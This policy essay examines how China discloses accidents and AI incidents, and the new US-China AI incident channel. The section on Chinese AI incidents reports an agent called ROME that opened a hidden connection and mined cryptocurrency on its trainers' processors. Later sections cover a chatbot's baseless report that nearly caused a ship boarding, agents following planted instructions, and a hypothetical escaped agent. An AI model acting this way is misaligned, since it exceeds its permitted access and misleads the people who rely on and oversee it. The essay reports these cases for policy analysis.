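On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people and injuring 172. Passengers were posting about it online within minutes. The next day workers broke up a wrecked carriage and buried it beside the track. When asked why, the railway ministry's spokesman said the burial had helped the rescue, and added, "Whether or not you believe it, I believe it." Rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive some 21 hours after the crash, after they had said there were no more survivors.

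Most people did not believe the official explanation. The New York Times counted 26 million messages about the crash on the two main microblogging services within days. Propaganda officials told newspapers not to investigate the cause, and several pulled finished pages. But by then workers had dug the carriage up again, and the premier, Wen Jiabao, had gone to Wenzhou and promised an open inquiry. The inquiry missed its September deadline and reported in late December. It blamed badly designed signalling equipment as well as the lightning that officials had first mentioned, and held 54 people responsible. The government also slowed its fastest trains and suspended approvals of new lines.

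The Wenzhou train crash is good evidence that concealment can strengthen a response inside China, because people were angry about the burial of the wreckage as well as the crash itself. It is weaker evidence about hidden accidents, because a train hanging from a viaduct was too visible to hide.

The response to a car crash in Anhui province was faster. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver assistance on when the system warned of an obstacle. The driver took over, and seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier, killing three students. Relatives posted about the crash, and on 1 April Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. On 16 April the industry ministry called in carmakers and told them to stop exaggerating what such systems can do and stop testing unfinished features on customers. In September the ministry published draft mandatory safety standards,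 and Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 cars to fix their software.

The crash does not fully explain the ministry's response, because regulators had already issued a notice in February tightening control of software updates. Still, the ministry acted against a favoured industry within 18 days. It could do so because the problem was domestic, the remedy was ready, and the companies could not refuse.

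### How AI incidents at Chinese companies have come out

In the best-documented case of a misbehaving agent at a Chinese company, the researchers disclosed it themselves. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from teams at Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. When a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, the researchers at first treated it as an ordinary security breach. They then found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The paper appeared at the end of December, but the passage about the incident attracted wide attention only in March 2026. The passage doesn't say when the incident happened, so the delay before disclosure is unknown.

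Other failures became public through outsiders or rumour. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' chats, open to the internet. Wiz told DeepSeek, which secured the database, and then published its findings. In October 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that an intern had sabotaged the training of its AI models. The company had dismissed him in August but spoke publicly only after the story had spread online.

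None of these cases reached the public through a government announcement, and none did as much damage outside the company involved as the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese developers may have had fewer serious incidents, noticed fewer, or disclosed fewer, and the public record is not enough to tell which. Other incidents like the one described in the ROME paper may have gone unpublished.

### The incident channel with the United States

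American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls that meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The arrangement did not outlast the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

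The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted the next day that Beijing had not said whether it would accept, and that the talks had not covered American limits on chip exports.

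Both governments announced an agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. In its English text, the White House said that the countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI means super intelligence. The English text from China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Chinese version mentions the channel in one short sentence, in the seventh of eight points (Yicai, *中美达成八点成果共识*, 2026). Separately, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon.

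The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. If Washington took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models, it could decide that a mistake by an everyday chatbot did not qualify.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel was for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he described each government quickly notifying the other of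 incidents involving its own models.

Three things were still unspecified on 17 November, the day before leaders gathered in Shenzhen for a regional summit:

- **The trigger.** Neither government had published a definition of a reportable incident. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes a dispute over who decides that a threat to national security is serious.
- **The deadline.** "Swiftly" is no more exact than the "forthwith" of the Early Notification Convention, and it comes from Bessent's remarks, not the agreed text.
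- **The operator.** Bessent and He led the first AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, but neither side had said who would staff the channel.

Who runs the channel would affect what information it could pass on. Inside China, reports of cyber incidents go to the CAC and the police, and reports of software flaws go to the industry ministry. The CAC and the ministry had only supporting roles in the earlier dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A trade official would have to get the facts from them before telling Washington anything.

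After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

### Would either government use it?

A government gains from sending a warning if the other side would otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and started breaking into American power companies, Beijing would have a strong reason to warn Washington. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues in Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two sides do not need to trust each other first, only to accept that they share vulnerabilities.

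A government has no such incentive to warn the other side about an incident the other side would never discover. The warning would show a rival what the model can do and how badly its developer controls it, and the rival might use that information. Both governments are therefore likely to use the channel for incidents that have already reached the other country, and only rarely for those confined to a developer's own machines.

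Americans also have reasons to keep AI incidents quiet. Huxiu relays a CNN report of 18 September that in the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were ready to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon would not comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If CNN's report is right, an AI error nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship, and the public learned of it months later from a leak.

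A Huxiu article suggests that this near miss led to the channel, because the talks in New York began two days after the CNN story. Neither government has made that connection, and the two leaders had already discussed an AI dialogue in May, though the story may have contributed to the proposal. The near miss is also a good test of the agreement, because an honest channel would have to carry this kind of news, and the Pentagon seems unlikely to volunteer it.

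The US government may also have less information to share than China's, because without a clear federal reporting duty the Treasury could learn of a breakout from news reports. Disclosure could also hurt American companies that sell abroad. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

Earlier direct lines have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the system would be easy to set up but that it was unclear whether anyone would use it effectively. He also noted that it has no role for companies, which would usually be the first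 to know about an incident.

### Fast at home, silent abroad?

Many observers would expect Beijing to act quickly against a dangerous AI system at home while telling foreigners little. The Xiaomi case supports the first half, and the Taishan nuclear plant in southern China offers evidence for the second. In 2021, fuel rods there leaked radioactive gas into a reactor's cooling water. A French company that helped run the plant asked the US government for permission to share American technical help, and CNN published the story on 14 June. Two days later, China's regulator confirmed that about five rods had failed. China had no clear duty to notify other countries, because the release posed no danger across a border.

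But the central government does not always act fast at home. It heard about the contaminated milk more than a month after city officials did, and SARS spread for months before it dismissed officials in April 2003. How fast it acts seems to depend on whether the news reaches it and whether the public already knows.

China does not always withhold information from foreigners. In March 2013, Chinese scientists identified human infections with a new bird flu, H7N9. The government notified the World Health Organization (WHO) on 31 March and immediately shared the virus's genetic sequences, and WHO praised it for doing so. China had learned from SARS, and the virus did not spread easily between people, so openness carried little risk. Seven years later, China was slower and less open about COVID-19 under the same international rules.

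Some Chinese institutions are publicly asking for more international exchange on AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It called for coordinated reporting across borders. The study had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, but it does not represent the Chinese government's position and does not cover military AI. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), when asked about the new US-China channel on AI, the foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington but that the United Nations should be the main forum.

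Based on this record, the prediction is most likely to hold for an incident that harms no foreigners and involves no foreign partner. If it does either, Beijing will probably confirm the main facts within days of someone else publishing them.

### What outsiders can test for themselves

Foreigners do not depend entirely on China to disclose problems with its AI models, because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download and study these models without the developer's permission. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran several DeepSeek models on its own servers. It found that agents built on one of them were, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

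A flat denial would be risky if the model had already been released. If a Chinese company said that the model could not have broken out of a test environment, a laboratory in London could build a similar environment and run the model in it. Researchers could also look for the same fault in other models built from it.

Outsiders can test a model's weights to learn what it tends to do, but they need logs to learn what it did in a particular incident on a company's servers. China's data security law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Outsiders also cannot test a model that its developer has not released, and several Chinese companies now keep their most capable models closed. Open release creates a new kind of hidden incident, because someone in any country can download a model and lose control of it, and the developer would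 have no log of the event and nothing to report.
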